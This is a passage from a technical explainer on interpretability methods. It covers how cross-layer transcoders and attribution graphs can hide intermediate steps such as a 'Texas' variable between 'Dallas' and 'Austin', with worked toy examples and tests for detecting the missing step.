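The last two columns are identical, so an analyst cannot determine from the graph which model it came from. An edge is a single number and does not show which part of the decoder column produced the effect. To distinguish the two models, the analyst would need other evidence, such as an independent estimate of the Texas direction to compare with the decoder column.

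Inhibiting the "Dallas" latent would not distinguish the two models, because setting it to zero removes 3.4 from the input of "say Austin" in both. Replacing it with an "Oakland" latent could also produce "Sacramento" in both, if the second model had memorised the answer for Oakland too. The analyst can't swap "Texas" for "California" either, because no "Texas" latent is active.

For partial absorption, the table uses the earlier toy model's proportions, 0.22 and 0.78. The graph would then show a weak path through "Texas" beside a strong shortcut from "Dallas", even though the model relies on the Texas direction for 3.0 of the 3.4.

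The direct edge in the published Dallas graph could have the same cause. It may represent a memorised association, a Texas direction carried by "Dallas" latents, or both. The inhibition experiments do not distinguish these possibilities, because Lindsey and colleagues clamped each group of latents to a negative multiple of its original activation. Pushing "Texas" latents below zero subtracts the Texas direction from the residual stream, so it could also cancel some of that direction from the "Dallas" latents.

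The graph can still contain a faint trace of the missing step. In the hypothetical graph, an early latent for the word "Dallas" would activate the absorbing latent in the middle layer, which is where the model looks up the state. But both latents have labels about Dallas, so an analyst would probably group them into one supernode, which would remove the edge between them from the simplified diagram.

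Ameisen and colleagues can add an inactive latent to a graph if they already suspect that it matters. With an absorbed latent, this could introduce a new error. The encoder for an absorbed "Texas" latent has to make an exception for Dallas, so the graph would show Dallas-specific inputs inhibiting "Texas". An analyst might conclude that the model suppresses the idea of Texas, when the suppression exists only in the dictionary.

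### If six latents shared "Texas"

After a clean split, the one active part carries the variable's whole influence, so pruning treats it like an undivided latent. Pruning becomes a problem when several parts are active together and each supplies a little of the direction. This is a realistic worry because Ameisen and colleagues often found many latents with similar roles in one graph.

In a second hypothetical graph, every path from a starting node to the output has four edges. One chain runs from the token "Dallas" through a "Dallas" latent, "Texas" and "say Austin" to the output. Another runs from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". A third starts at the token "state" and reaches the output through three other latents.

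| Nodes | Influence of each | Combined influence |
|---|---|---|
| "say Austin" | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| "Dallas" (token and latent) | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| "Texas" | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| "capital" (token and latent) and "say a capital" | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| "state" (token) and the three latents after it | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Many weak nodes | below 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Total | | 4.00 |

The pruning limit is 80% of 4.00, or 3.20. With a single "Texas" latent, the rule keeps "say Austin", the two "Dallas" nodes, "Texas" and the three nodes of the "capital" chain, for a total of 3.12. The next node would bring the total to 3.25, which is over the limit, so the rule stops. The pruned graph contains the whole route from Dallas to Austin.

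If six latents, all active on this prompt, share "Texas" equally, each has an influence of 0.08 and ranks below the "state" nodes. The running total is 3.16 after the "state" nodes are added, and the first "Texas" latent would raise it to 3.24, so the rule drops all six. It keeps four "state" nodes, though each has only about a quarter of the "Texas" latents' combined influence.

More generally, let $m$ be the influence of the strongest part, $H$ the combined influence of all nodes stronger than it, and $S$ the total. Ignoring ties, the rule drops every part exactly when

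$$H + m > 0.8\,S.$$

The strength of the largest part matters more than the number of parts. In this example, three equal parts would each have an influence of 0.16, enough to rank above the "state" nodes, so the rule would keep all three. Four equal parts would each have an influence of 0.12, and the rule would drop them all.

The pruned graph would contain an influential "Dallas" latent that leads nowhere, and an attentive analyst might notice the gap. But if "Dallas" also had a weak direct edge to "say Austin", that edge would be the only route left between them. Step 5 also rescales the inputs that remain after nodes are removed, so the weak edge would make up a larger share of them, and an analyst could easily mistake it for a shortcut.

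Analysts can look for this error by changing the pruning threshold. With a 90% threshold, the limit in the example is 3.60 and five of the six latents return. No threshold would bring back an absorbed "Texas" latent, because its influence is zero before pruning begins.

Lindsey and colleagues tagged some key nodes in their published graphs so that an extra round of pruning would keep them. Tagging protects only the steps that the analyst has already recognised.

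### What grouping repairs

If the parts of a split survive pruning, a supernode can put them back together. Ameisen and colleagues compute the edge from a source group $U$ to a target group $V$ as

$$\frac{\sum_{v \in V} f_v \sum_{u \in U} A_{vu}}{\sum_{v \in V} f_v},$$

where $A_{vu}$ is the share of $v$'s input that comes from $u$, and $f_v$ is the fraction of $v$'s input that comes from outside its own group. In the six-latent example, each "Texas" latent supplies $0.08/0.78$, or about 10%, of the input to "say Austin". Grouping all six gives an edge of 62%, exactly what a single "Texas" latent would have had.

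The repair works only if the analyst recognises that the parts belong together, and it applies to one prompt at a time. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them, but found none. A "say 'during'" supernode would therefore have to contain different latents on different prompts. The latents also tended to be less general in larger CLTs.

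Grouping latents into supernodes does not fix absorption, which Ameisen and colleagues also list as a limitation. A supernode containing every latent labelled "Texas" still misses Dallas, just as a union of those latents would.

Labels can be wrong even for tasks where researchers can check them thoroughly. For arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues could run the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see when each latent was active. This exposed numerous mistakes in the labels they had given from text examples alone. For instance, they had labeled one latent "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. A diagram with the wrong label would show the result of the addition a step too early. For concepts such as states and cities, researchers have no complete set of cases to check.

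Grouping also requires judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering latents automatically, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They sometimes grouped latents by the contexts that activate them and sometimes by their effects or connections, depending on the mechanism they wanted to describe. Researchers who group latents this way risk choosing groups that fit the answer they expect. Lindsey and colleagues reduced that risk by fixing their labels and groups before measuring the results of any intervention.

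One analyst, who annotated the Dallas graph by hand over several days, describes a more systematic approach in *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*. It compares how latents respond to prompts that share a concept but differ in context. If the prompts covered enough Texan cities, the comparison could reveal that a "Texas" latent is silent on some of them.

### A variable inside an error node

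If no latent has learned the Texas direction, it ends up in an error node. In the earlier example, an error node at the position of "Dallas" would have an edge of 3 to "say Austin".

This failure is easier to detect than absorption because the graph shows that something unexplained affected the answer. But error nodes have outgoing edges and no incoming ones, so the graph omits the link from "Dallas" to "Texas". It credits "Dallas" with only 0.4 of the 3.4 units that depended on it, so an analyst might conclude that the city barely mattered.

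Errors of this kind can be large. The normalised reconstruction error was 21.7% for the 30-million-latent CLT for Haiku and about 11.5% for the 10-million-latent CLT for the 18-layer model. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs for the smaller model, 61% of the influence on the output started at the prompt's tokens and 39% at error nodes.

Error nodes sometimes hide nearly all of a computation. When Haiku refused a scrambled-letter request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues could see latents related to refusal but could not trace where they came from. Their simplified graphs also merge the error nodes from all layers into one per token position, so a reader cannot tell which layer the missing computation happened in.

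Ameisen and colleagues score each graph by the share of influence that comes from identified nodes rather than error nodes. A high score offers some protection against losing variables in error nodes, but it doesn't protect against absorption. The absorbed dictionary in the worked example reconstructs the MLP's output exactly, so its graph would have no error node and could get a perfect score.

### What perturbation experiments can confirm

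To test how well graphs predict the original model's behaviour, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each latent in turn on 20 prompts and measured the change in the latents downstream of it. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, so the connections a graph does show are a fairly good guide to real ones.

In a stricter test, they made the same change in the replacement model and the original and compared all later activations. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Discrepancies compounded from layer to layer, so predictions were reasonably good a few layers downstream but much worse many layers downstream. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse. Claims about a chain from a city's name in an early layer to an answer near the output are therefore less secure than claims about neighbouring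 steps.

The perturbation test is also easiest to pass when absorption has removed a step from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with attention frozen, a perturbation is almost bound to confirm a direct edge, because it measures the same linear effect that the researchers used to compute the edge. Only indirect effects really test the graph, such as a fall in "Austin" after suppressing "Dallas" has weakened "Texas". Absorption replaces such a chain with one direct edge, so the test would almost automatically confirm the false shortcut.

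The published case studies use coarser checks. The researchers usually perturb whole supernodes, choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect, and check whether other supernodes and the output change in the expected direction. They often have to push latents well beyond their normal range to change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to effects on the model's output, which are simple to interpret and free of these artefacts. One example is the change from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

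No such experiment is possible when the latent is missing, a problem Lindsey and colleagues faced with rhyming poems. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Haiku activated latents for "rabbit" and "habit" before starting the second line, and intervening on these latents changed how the line ended. But the researchers found latents for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. For the rest, they could not tell whether the model had not planned a word or the CLT had no latent for the planned word.

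## Dictionaries that span layers and skip computed steps

A cross-layer transcoder can omit a step of a computation even when its latents match the model's features well within each layer. Each latent can write to all later layers, so an early latent can supply the result of a later step, making a latent at that step unnecessary. Researchers accept this risk because cross-layer latents make attribution graphs much shorter.

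### One feature repeated over many layers

Features often persist through a model. A "Copenhagen" feature that appears in an early layer may still be there ten layers later, with several MLPs strengthening it along the way. Researchers who train a separate transcoder for each layer (*per-layer transcoders*, or PLTs) may get a new "Copenhagen" latent at every layer. In *CLT-Forge*, a paper on an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) name such duplicates as one reason attribution graphs grow to hundreds of nodes.

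Several MLPs may also each add part of the same feature. This is called *cross-layer superposition*, and an early note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gave it as a motivation for crosscoders.

A CLT can cover a persistent or jointly built feature with a single latent. Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs and PLTs with 10 million latents each and found that the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 edges in CLT graphs and 3.7 in PLT graphs. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contained a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, all of which the CLT replaced with latents in layer 1. Shorter paths also make a graph less fragile, because one missing latent is enough to stop an analyst from tracing a path any further back.

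The same prompt shows the disadvantage. In the PLT graph, the Copenhagen latents activate a "Denmark" latent, and the two groups then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the exchange also happens in the model, the CLT misrepresents how the model works.

A latent that writes to ten layers can represent two different kinds of computation. Ten MLPs may be adding to one feature, with no layer depending on a separate result from the layer before. Or an early MLP may write an intermediate result, such as "Texas", which a later MLP uses to compute another, such as "Austin". An analyst needs to see two steps in the second case, but the training objective doesn't distinguish it from the first.

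### What it costs to write to another layer

Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream that enters the MLP at layer $\ell$, and $y^{\ell}$ the MLP's output. A CLT computes its latents' activations $a^{\ell}$ and its prediction $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ as

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

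In the version that Ameisen and colleagues trained, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell,\,i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\|w_i^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big),$$

where $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose. The vector $w_i^{\ell}$ is the *concatenated decoder* of latent $i$, made by joining its decoder columns for all the layers it writes to into one long vector.

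Because the penalty depends on the length of that long vector, it is smaller for one latent that writes to many layers than for separate latents that each write to one. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers has a concatenated decoder of length $\sqrt{1+1+\dots+1} = \sqrt{N}$, while the lengths for $N$ separate latents would add up to $N$. For nine layers, the lengths are 3 and 9. The tanh function increases this advantage because it levels off at 1, so a single latent never adds more than $\lambda$ to the penalty, however many layers it writes to.

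Suppose an early MLP reads "Dallas" and writes a Texas direction $t$, and a later MLP at the same position reads $t$ and writes an Austin direction $u$. Both directions have length one. A faithful dictionary uses two active latents, whose decoder lengths sum to 2. A shortcut dictionary uses one early latent that responds to Dallas and writes $t$ to the early MLP's output and $u$ to the later MLP's output. Its concatenated decoder has length $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both dictionaries reconstruct both outputs exactly.

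The saving is $2-\sqrt{2}$, the same as for two orthogonal features in absorption. This is because the concatenated outputs of two layers behave like one larger activation, in which anything written to the first layer is orthogonal to anything written to the second.

Shallow networks usually need many more units than deep ones to compute the same function, and a shortcut might likewise need a separate latent for each Texan city. The sparsity penalty applies only to active latents, so the shortcut adds no more to the penalty on any one prompt than a general latent would, provided the dictionary has room for all the city latents.

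### A two-step network and its one-step copy

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) tested whether training produces such shortcuts, using a small network they built by hand so that they knew its steps. The work began as a one-week research sprint. It is on the website of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, which doesn't specify whether it was a main-conference or workshop paper.

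The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Each input is $+1$ or $-1$. Four neurons in layer 0 check the two ways in which each pair can differ:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

One neuron in layer 1 combines them:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

If both pairs differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1 and one of $g$ and $h$ is 1, so $i = 2-1 = 1$. Otherwise $i = 0$. Each of the nine values has a separate dimension in the residual stream.

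Lange and colleagues trained a CLT, with 32 latents for each layer, and a PLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT used eight latents, all in layer 0, yet it reconstructed both layers' outputs for all 16 inputs. Four correspond to the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and set the intermediate and final values directly. The other four each detect a case in which one XOR is false, and cancel the values that should not be there.

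The PLT kept the second step. Its latent in layer 1 read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ and was active only on the four inputs for which the expression is true, like the neuron it replaced. This result was not guaranteed, because the original inputs are still in the residual stream at layer 1, and four latents that read those instead could have been equally sparse.

The saving is easy to count with a simpler lookup table than the one the CLT learned. In this table, each of the 12 inputs $s$ with at least one true XOR has a layer-0 latent that computes $\text{ReLU}(s \cdot x - 3)$, where $x$ is the current input. The latent is 1 when $x = s$ and 0 on the other 15 inputs, so it can write the correct values for $s$ to both layers.

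| Inputs | Number | Active latents, true steps | Active latents, lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both XORs true | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| One XOR true | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither true | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 1.25 | 0.75 |

Half of the saving comes from merging latents within layer 0, which a PLT could also do. The other half comes from dropping the latent for the second step, which depends on writing across layers.

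Ameisen and colleagues had hoped that training a CLT to match every layer's output, instead of just the model's final answer, would help keep the CLT's mechanism faithful. The Boolean network shows that this is not enough, because the CLT matched both layers exactly but left out a step without which the network cannot produce its answer.

One reader objected in the online discussion of the work that a single layer can compute this function, so it may not matter which circuit the CLT shows. Lange and colleagues replied that a CLT is supposed to explain how the original model solved the task, and this model used two steps. That is the right standard for judging whether a model computed an intermediate variable.

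Another reader suggested a more practical test: trying inputs other than $+1$ and $-1$ to see whether the CLT and the network then disagree. The simple lookup table fails this test. With $a=2$, $b=-1$, $c=1$ and $d=1$, the network gives $e=2$ and therefore $i=1$. The lookup table also gives $e=2$ but gives $i=0$, because the only active latent is the one for an input whose second XOR is false.

The reader cared about an unfaithful circuit only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Lange and colleagues found this test interesting but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement, since two networks could multiply numbers by different methods and agree on every input. The disagreement matters less in practice, because researchers can rarely check all inputs and have little reason to expect a dictionary with the wrong steps to match the model on the rest.

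### Signs of skipping in language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a large language model, so the evidence from these models is indirect. If CLTs tend to learn shortcuts, more of their latents should be active in the early layers, because latents there can write to the most layers.

Lange and colleagues trained CLTs and PLTs on GPT-2 small with 10,000 latents per layer, adjusting the penalty so that an average layer had about 12 to 15 active latents. Layer 0 of the CLT often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while the number in the PLT was similar across layers. They trained the layers of both jointly, so the difference is unlikely to come from the activations themselves or from joint training.

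They then compared attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B by adding up, layer by layer, the positive contributions to the model's most likely next token. The total grew roughly linearly with depth in the PLT graphs, but in the CLT graphs nearly all of it came from latents in layers 0 and 1. They report using 60 prompts, split equally between memorised passages, prompts they wrote and random internet text, although a figure caption lists 45.

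This second comparison is weaker than the first because the Gemma dictionaries came from two different projects and may differ in more than whether their latents can write across layers. Attribution to an early latent also does not show that the dictionary skipped a step. Even a faithful CLT would attribute to layer 1 everything that a persistent "Copenhagen" feature contributes later, because the latent reads from that layer.

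The pattern is milder in a larger model. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base, with the distribution of 360 active latents across layers learned during training. Layer 3 received 13.8, far more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, and the researchers attributed this to the advantage Lange and colleagues had described. But the middle layers, which are hardest to reconstruct, received about as many, peaking at 14.4 in layer 16. Layer 36 received only 0.9, partly because earlier latents already supplied some of its output.

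So the bias towards early latents appears in more than one model, but its size varies, and the middle layers can still have active latents. A count of active latents also can't show whether any of them represents a particular variable.

### Two accounts of one licence

The most concrete case from a real model involves the MIT licence, a standard text that grants permission to use software. Gemma-2-2B has memorised the licence, and after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" it predicts "sell" with almost 100% probability. Lange and colleagues asked whether the model relies only on recall here or also uses its general knowledge of grammar.

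Two groups of late-layer latents are important in the PLT graph. One promotes all forms of the word, such as "sell", "sold" and "sale". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. Together they single out "sell". In this account, the model's general circuits operate as usual, and a few memorised associations correct their result.

The CLT graph also has a "sell" latent and one that is active on the commas in this particular list. Both connect mainly to latents in layers 0 and 1, which either identify single tokens or are active on almost any input. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the group for present-tense verbs. An analyst with only this graph would conclude that the model simply looks up the next word.

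Several tests support the existence of the verb feature. The researchers had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The PLT latents were active where expected in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of the others. Steering these latents with a factor of $-0.7$ changed the model's answer from "sell" to "selling". In a made-up licence with a similar list, steering changed the predictions to words like "publishing" and "licensing". The feature therefore affects grammar outside the memorised text, so absorbing it into a latent for the MIT licence would hide a general feature.

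These results don't settle which account is right. Steering shows that the direction can change a verb's form, but not that the model normally uses it to produce "sell". Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the model may use a shallow lookup here, in which case the CLT is correct and the PLT shows an intermediate step that the model doesn't compute. The PLT latents also missed 9 of the 20 suitable prompts, so they don't fully capture the model's grammar.

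A reader thought the case might show only that this CLT happened to miss one middle-layer feature. The researchers answered that this was their point, since the penalty biases every CLT towards missing such features, and that they were working on further cases. The penalty makes a systematic cause plausible, but one example is not enough to distinguish it from an ordinary gap in one dictionary. Either way, an analyst looking for "Texas" cannot conclude that an answer was memorised just because a CLT graph has no middle step.

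### A transcoder that memorises what the model computes

Restricting each latent to one layer would prevent this kind of skipping, but a single-layer transcoder can still learn the wrong mechanism. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note that Olah asks readers to treat as preliminary, gives an example of this in which the true mechanism is very simple.

The model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. Two ReLU units per number do this exactly:

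$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

In the training data, most numbers are zero and the others are random values between $-1$ and $1$. A transcoder trained on these data learned almost exactly the expected units. Olah then made 5% of the data copies of a single input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The model treats $p$ like any other input, but the transcoder acquired a latent of the form

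$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\,p \cdot x - b),$$

which recognises $p$ and writes the whole answer at once. (Here $\lambda$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training.) The transcoder kept its latents for the first three numbers, but their encoders had turned so that they were silent on $p$. One active latent thus did the work of three.

The transcoder had memorised an input that the model had not. Olah found that this depends on the product of the input's frequency and the strength of the sparsity penalty. A transcoder trained on a real model could likewise memorise text that recurs often in its training data, such as a software licence, although he did not test this.

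The error appears when the input changes slightly. Let $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, and ignore the other latents. On $p$, the memorising latent has activation $3-2=1$ and gives the right answer. If the first number drops to 0.5, the model returns 0.5, 1 and 1. The latent's activation falls to 0.5, so the latent returns 0.5 for all three outputs.

Olah's remedy uses this sensitivity. The *Jacobian* of a layer is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes a little. At $p$, the model's Jacobian is diagonal, because each output depends only on its own input. The memorising latent makes every one of the three outputs depend on all three inputs. *Jacobian matching* adds the difference between the two tables to the training loss:

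$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2 ,$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Computing the full tables would be too expensive for a real model. But the effect of both on random vectors gives an estimate that is right on average and cheap to compute.

In the toy model, this removed the memorising latent, though some other latents remained slightly rotated. Olah warns that a transcoder could get around this by learning latents with large weights that are barely active, which would correct the Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. The match also shouldn't be perfect in a real model. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian contains small effects from those features, which a good transcoder should leave out.

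Jacobian matching, applied layer by layer, would penalise the shortcut in the Boolean network. When the expression is true, a small increase in $e$ raises $i$ by the same amount in the original layer 1. The CLT has no active latents in that layer, so its prediction of $i$ doesn't respond to $e$. But Jacobian matching would also penalise a CLT that used one latent for a feature that really persists, because the later MLPs respond to their own inputs in that case too. It might therefore remove some of the short paths that led researchers to adopt CLTs.

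### How these errors compare with absorption

In all three cases, one specific latent activates in place of several more general ones. This lowers the number of active latents while the reconstruction stays accurate, so an error node does not reveal the substitution. The cases differ in what the latent replaces and what the dictionary loses.

| | Absorption | Memorised input | Skipped step |
|---|---|---|---|
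| What one latent takes over | A general feature at the same layer | Several features at the same layer | The result of a later layer |
| What makes this possible | One feature implies another | One input recurs often | An early layer's input suffices to predict a later layer's output |
| What the dictionary loses | The general latent, on some inputs | The general latents, on that input | The later latent, possibly on all inputs |

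An absorbed "Texas" latent still exists and would be active on a prompt about a lesser-known town, so an analyst can find the gap by trying more cities. When a dictionary skips a computed step, it may have no latent for that step at all, as in the Boolean network, where none of the CLT's layer-1 latents was active on any input.

The intermediate values are still present when the CLT skips a step. Its layer-0 latents write the correct $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ because they have to reconstruct the output of layer 0, and a linear probe on the reconstruction could read these values. But the CLT doesn't connect them to the answer, so someone comparing decoder columns with a probe for "Texas" could find the direction and still miss that a later step uses it.

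A dictionary that kept both general and specific latents might avoid absorption within a layer, but it could still let an early latent write the final result.

Olah separates faithfulness from simplicity. A skipped step makes a dictionary's account of the model's computation false, and absorption in a transcoder can do the same. Feature splitting mainly makes the account harder to read.

### Crosscoders that write to every layer but read from few

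Similarly, the layers a crosscoder latent writes to are a poor guide to where its information comes from. Shi and colleagues distinguish *acausal* crosscoders, which read from and write to every layer they cover, from causal versions, which read at one layer and write to that layer and later ones, as CLTs do. On an 18-layer model, acausal crosscoders reached a lower loss than per-layer autoencoders with the same total number of latents.

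Because an acausal latent reads all layers at once, one might expect it to detect features that persist across them. Researchers have usually checked this by measuring the length of a latent's decoder column at each layer. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, compared this with a more direct measure. They set the activations of one layer to zero at the crosscoder's input and recorded the average relative change in the latent's activation. If $S^{\ell}$ is that change for layer $\ell$, the latent's *functional coherence* is

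$$\frac{\sum_{\ell} S^{\ell}}{\max_{\ell} S^{\ell}} .$$

One score measures how many layers a latent depends on. It is 1 for a latent that depends on a single layer and 8 for one that depends equally on eight. In crosscoders trained on eight layers of Pythia-410M, the average score was about 2, while the corresponding measure based on decoder lengths was above 7. A typical latent therefore wrote to all eight layers about equally but took its information from only one or two.

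A crosscoder can give a "Texas" latent long decoder columns at all eight layers even if it detects Texas in only one, because the layers are correlated and it can reconstruct the others from that one. An analyst could easily misread those columns as evidence that the crosscoder found Texas in every layer. The low score describes how the crosscoder reads the model, but it doesn't show where the model keeps the variable, since a latent may read one layer simply because the others repeat the same information.

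Demou and colleagues built each latent's weights at the different layers from a small set of shared patterns, so the weights were no longer independent across layers. During training, they also hid each layer's activations from the encoder at random 5% of the time but still required the dictionary to reconstruct them, so a latent that relied on a single layer would sometimes fail. Sharing patterns alone did not raise functional coherence, but the two changes together roughly doubled it.

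The results for Gemma-2-2B show what this bought. The F1 score is an average over six text-classification tasks.

| Dictionary | Squared error | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 1.58 | 64.8 |
| Standard crosscoder | 3.29 | 51.2 |
| Shared patterns only | 2.03 | 81.9 |
| Shared patterns and hidden layers | 2.07 | 73.0 |

Both new versions are much better than the standard crosscoder, but the more coherent of the two is the worse classifier. Depending on more layers therefore does not guarantee tracking a concept well. These figures come from one training run per model and version, with one dictionary size.

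Latents with high coherence tended to represent meanings, while those with low coherence tended to detect digits, punctuation and fragments of words. The number of latents in the Gemma model that GPT-4o-mini judged to have a clear meaning rose from 405 to 3,319.

One of the best examples, with a coherence of 6.9, is a latent described as "US states and cities", which responds to Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, Maryland and Florida. The concept is sensible, but the latent doesn't help show whether a model went from a city to its state, because it would be active for either. Demou and colleagues did not test for absorption or for missing steps.

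### Changing the penalty, the span and the budget

For CLTs, Lange and colleagues think the most promising quick change is to replace the length of the concatenated decoder with the sum of the decoder lengths for each layer. A latent that writes to $N$ layers would then have a total length of $N$ instead of $\sqrt{N}$. In the Dallas example, the shortcut's total length would rise from 1.41 to 2, the same as for two separate latents. This removes the shortcut's length advantage but doesn't make training favor the true steps.

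They had not tried it, but a reader who had, on Qwen 3, reported little difference in how active latents were spread over the layers. The decoder lengths and activations varied more, which made it harder to choose the constant $c$ inside the tanh.

The tanh may explain this disappointing result. If $c$ times the activation is 1, the penalty for the shortcut is $\tanh(\sqrt{2}) = 0.89$ with the concatenated length and $\tanh(2) = 0.96$ with the summed length, but the penalty for two separate latents is $2\tanh(1) = 1.52$. The shortcut therefore keeps most of its advantage when the lengths are summed. Applying the tanh to each layer's length separately, and then adding the results, would eliminate this advantage.

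Separate lengths might also make a persistent feature in a CLT look as if it belonged to a single layer. A similar problem occurs in crosscoders used to compare models. A note on that use, also in the Transformer Circuits Thread, explains that summing the lengths separately encourages latents that belong to one model only, while a joint length does not. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Dumas, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that most latents that seemed to exist only in a chat-trained model, judging by their decoders, were also present in the original model at a different strength.

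Another proposal is to limit how far a latent can write, for instance to the next five layers. In a model with 80 layers, this would reduce the number of decoder matrices from over 3,000 to about 400, so training would take much less compute. A single latent could no longer link an early mention of Dallas directly to an answer near the output. It could still skip a step within its five layers, and a feature that lasts for 40 layers would again need a chain of latents. Lange and colleagues offer this as a pragmatic compromise and have not tested it.

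Zhuo and colleagues' Cross-Layer TopK gives all layers a shared budget of latents. For each token, it ranks the latents of all 36 layers together and keeps the 360 with the highest scores, whereas an ordinary TopK version would keep ten in each layer. This left 27.1% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 27.6% for ten per layer and 32.2% for a JumpReLU CLT that used more latents. On 100 prompts, the share of influence that reached the output without passing through an error node was 0.62, compared with 0.58 for ten per layer.

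Like absorption, a skipped step doesn't necessarily worsen either measure. The method may make skipping easier. Each latent's score is its activation multiplied by the length of its concatenated decoder, so writing to more layers raises its chance of selection, and it still counts as only one active latent. Selecting a fixed ten latents per layer prevents any layer from being left empty, but it doesn't ensure that any of the ten represents the missing variable.

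Training usually minimises reconstruction error as a proxy for how faithfully the CLT can replace the model's MLPs. When Draye and colleagues optimised a measure of replacement directly, the results were unstable and noisy.

*Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, an early-stage project on the six-layer model Pythia-70m, allows each latent to depend on only a limited set of earlier latents and adds a loss term intended to keep those connections faithful to the original model. Many latents stopped activating, and splitting remained. One latent for capitalised words after "of" still had 169 inputs, most of which seemed to respond to "of" in different contexts, although a single "of" latent would have been enough.

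## Testing whether a step is really absent

When no latent for X is active, an analyst has to examine the model's own activations to find out whether the model computed X. Four tests can help: probing for X, finding what carries it, changing its value, and cutting the link between the layer that writes it and the layer that reads it.

In the Dallas example, the tests have to determine whether the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin or directly from Dallas to Austin.

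Before testing, the analyst should check that the model answers the full question correctly and can also answer each step separately: which state contains Dallas, and what the capital of Texas is. A model that has not learned where Dallas is cannot have used that fact. But a model can have learned both facts without combining them. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave Llama 3 3B eighteen two-step tasks. Depending on the task, the model failed 20% to 100% of the examples where it could do each step separately.

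### Probing every layer and position

To probe for Texas, the analyst collects prompts about many cities, in Texas and elsewhere, and trains a separate linear probe at each layer and token position. If a probe is accurate on cities it wasn't trained on, the activations at that layer and position contain information about whether the city is in Texas.

The probe should be tested on cities left out of its training, and Dallas has to be one of them. With a few thousand dimensions, a linear probe can usually separate a few hundred cities into any two groups, even random ones, so high accuracy on the training cities shows very little. The analyst should also pick the best layer and position on one set of held-out prompts and measure accuracy on another. A model with 26 layers and a prompt of 12 tokens requires 312 probes, and if each has a 5% chance of looking successful by accident, about 16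 will.

A successful probe shows only that the information is present. The model's representation of Dallas might always include its state, even when the question doesn't call for it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models retrieved the *bridge entity* (the intermediate answer, here Texas) but often did not use it in their higher layers.

A failed probe is even weaker evidence, because the model may represent X in a way that no linear probe can read. Some other methods need no labelled examples. The *logit lens* takes an intermediate activation and applies the matrix that the model normally uses after its last layer to score possible next tokens. *Patchscopes* inserts the activation into a second prompt and lets the model continue from there. Neither method can memorise a list of cities, but both can miss a variable that the model does not represent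 in a form close to words.

Relying on X appearing before the answer is also risky. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions that Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. On two-step questions, the bridge entity became decodable at the subject's position at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at the final position at layer 10.1. On four-step questions the order reversed, with the answer appearing at layer 4.2 and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6.

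Liu and colleagues suggest that the model retrieves several likely entities early and in parallel, then selects among them in later attention layers. The gap is small and Patchscopes is noisy in early layers, but the reversal persisted when they filtered out unreliable outputs. An answer that appears before X cannot initially have come from X, though the model may still use X later to confirm the answer or choose between candidates.

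### Projecting latents and error onto the probe

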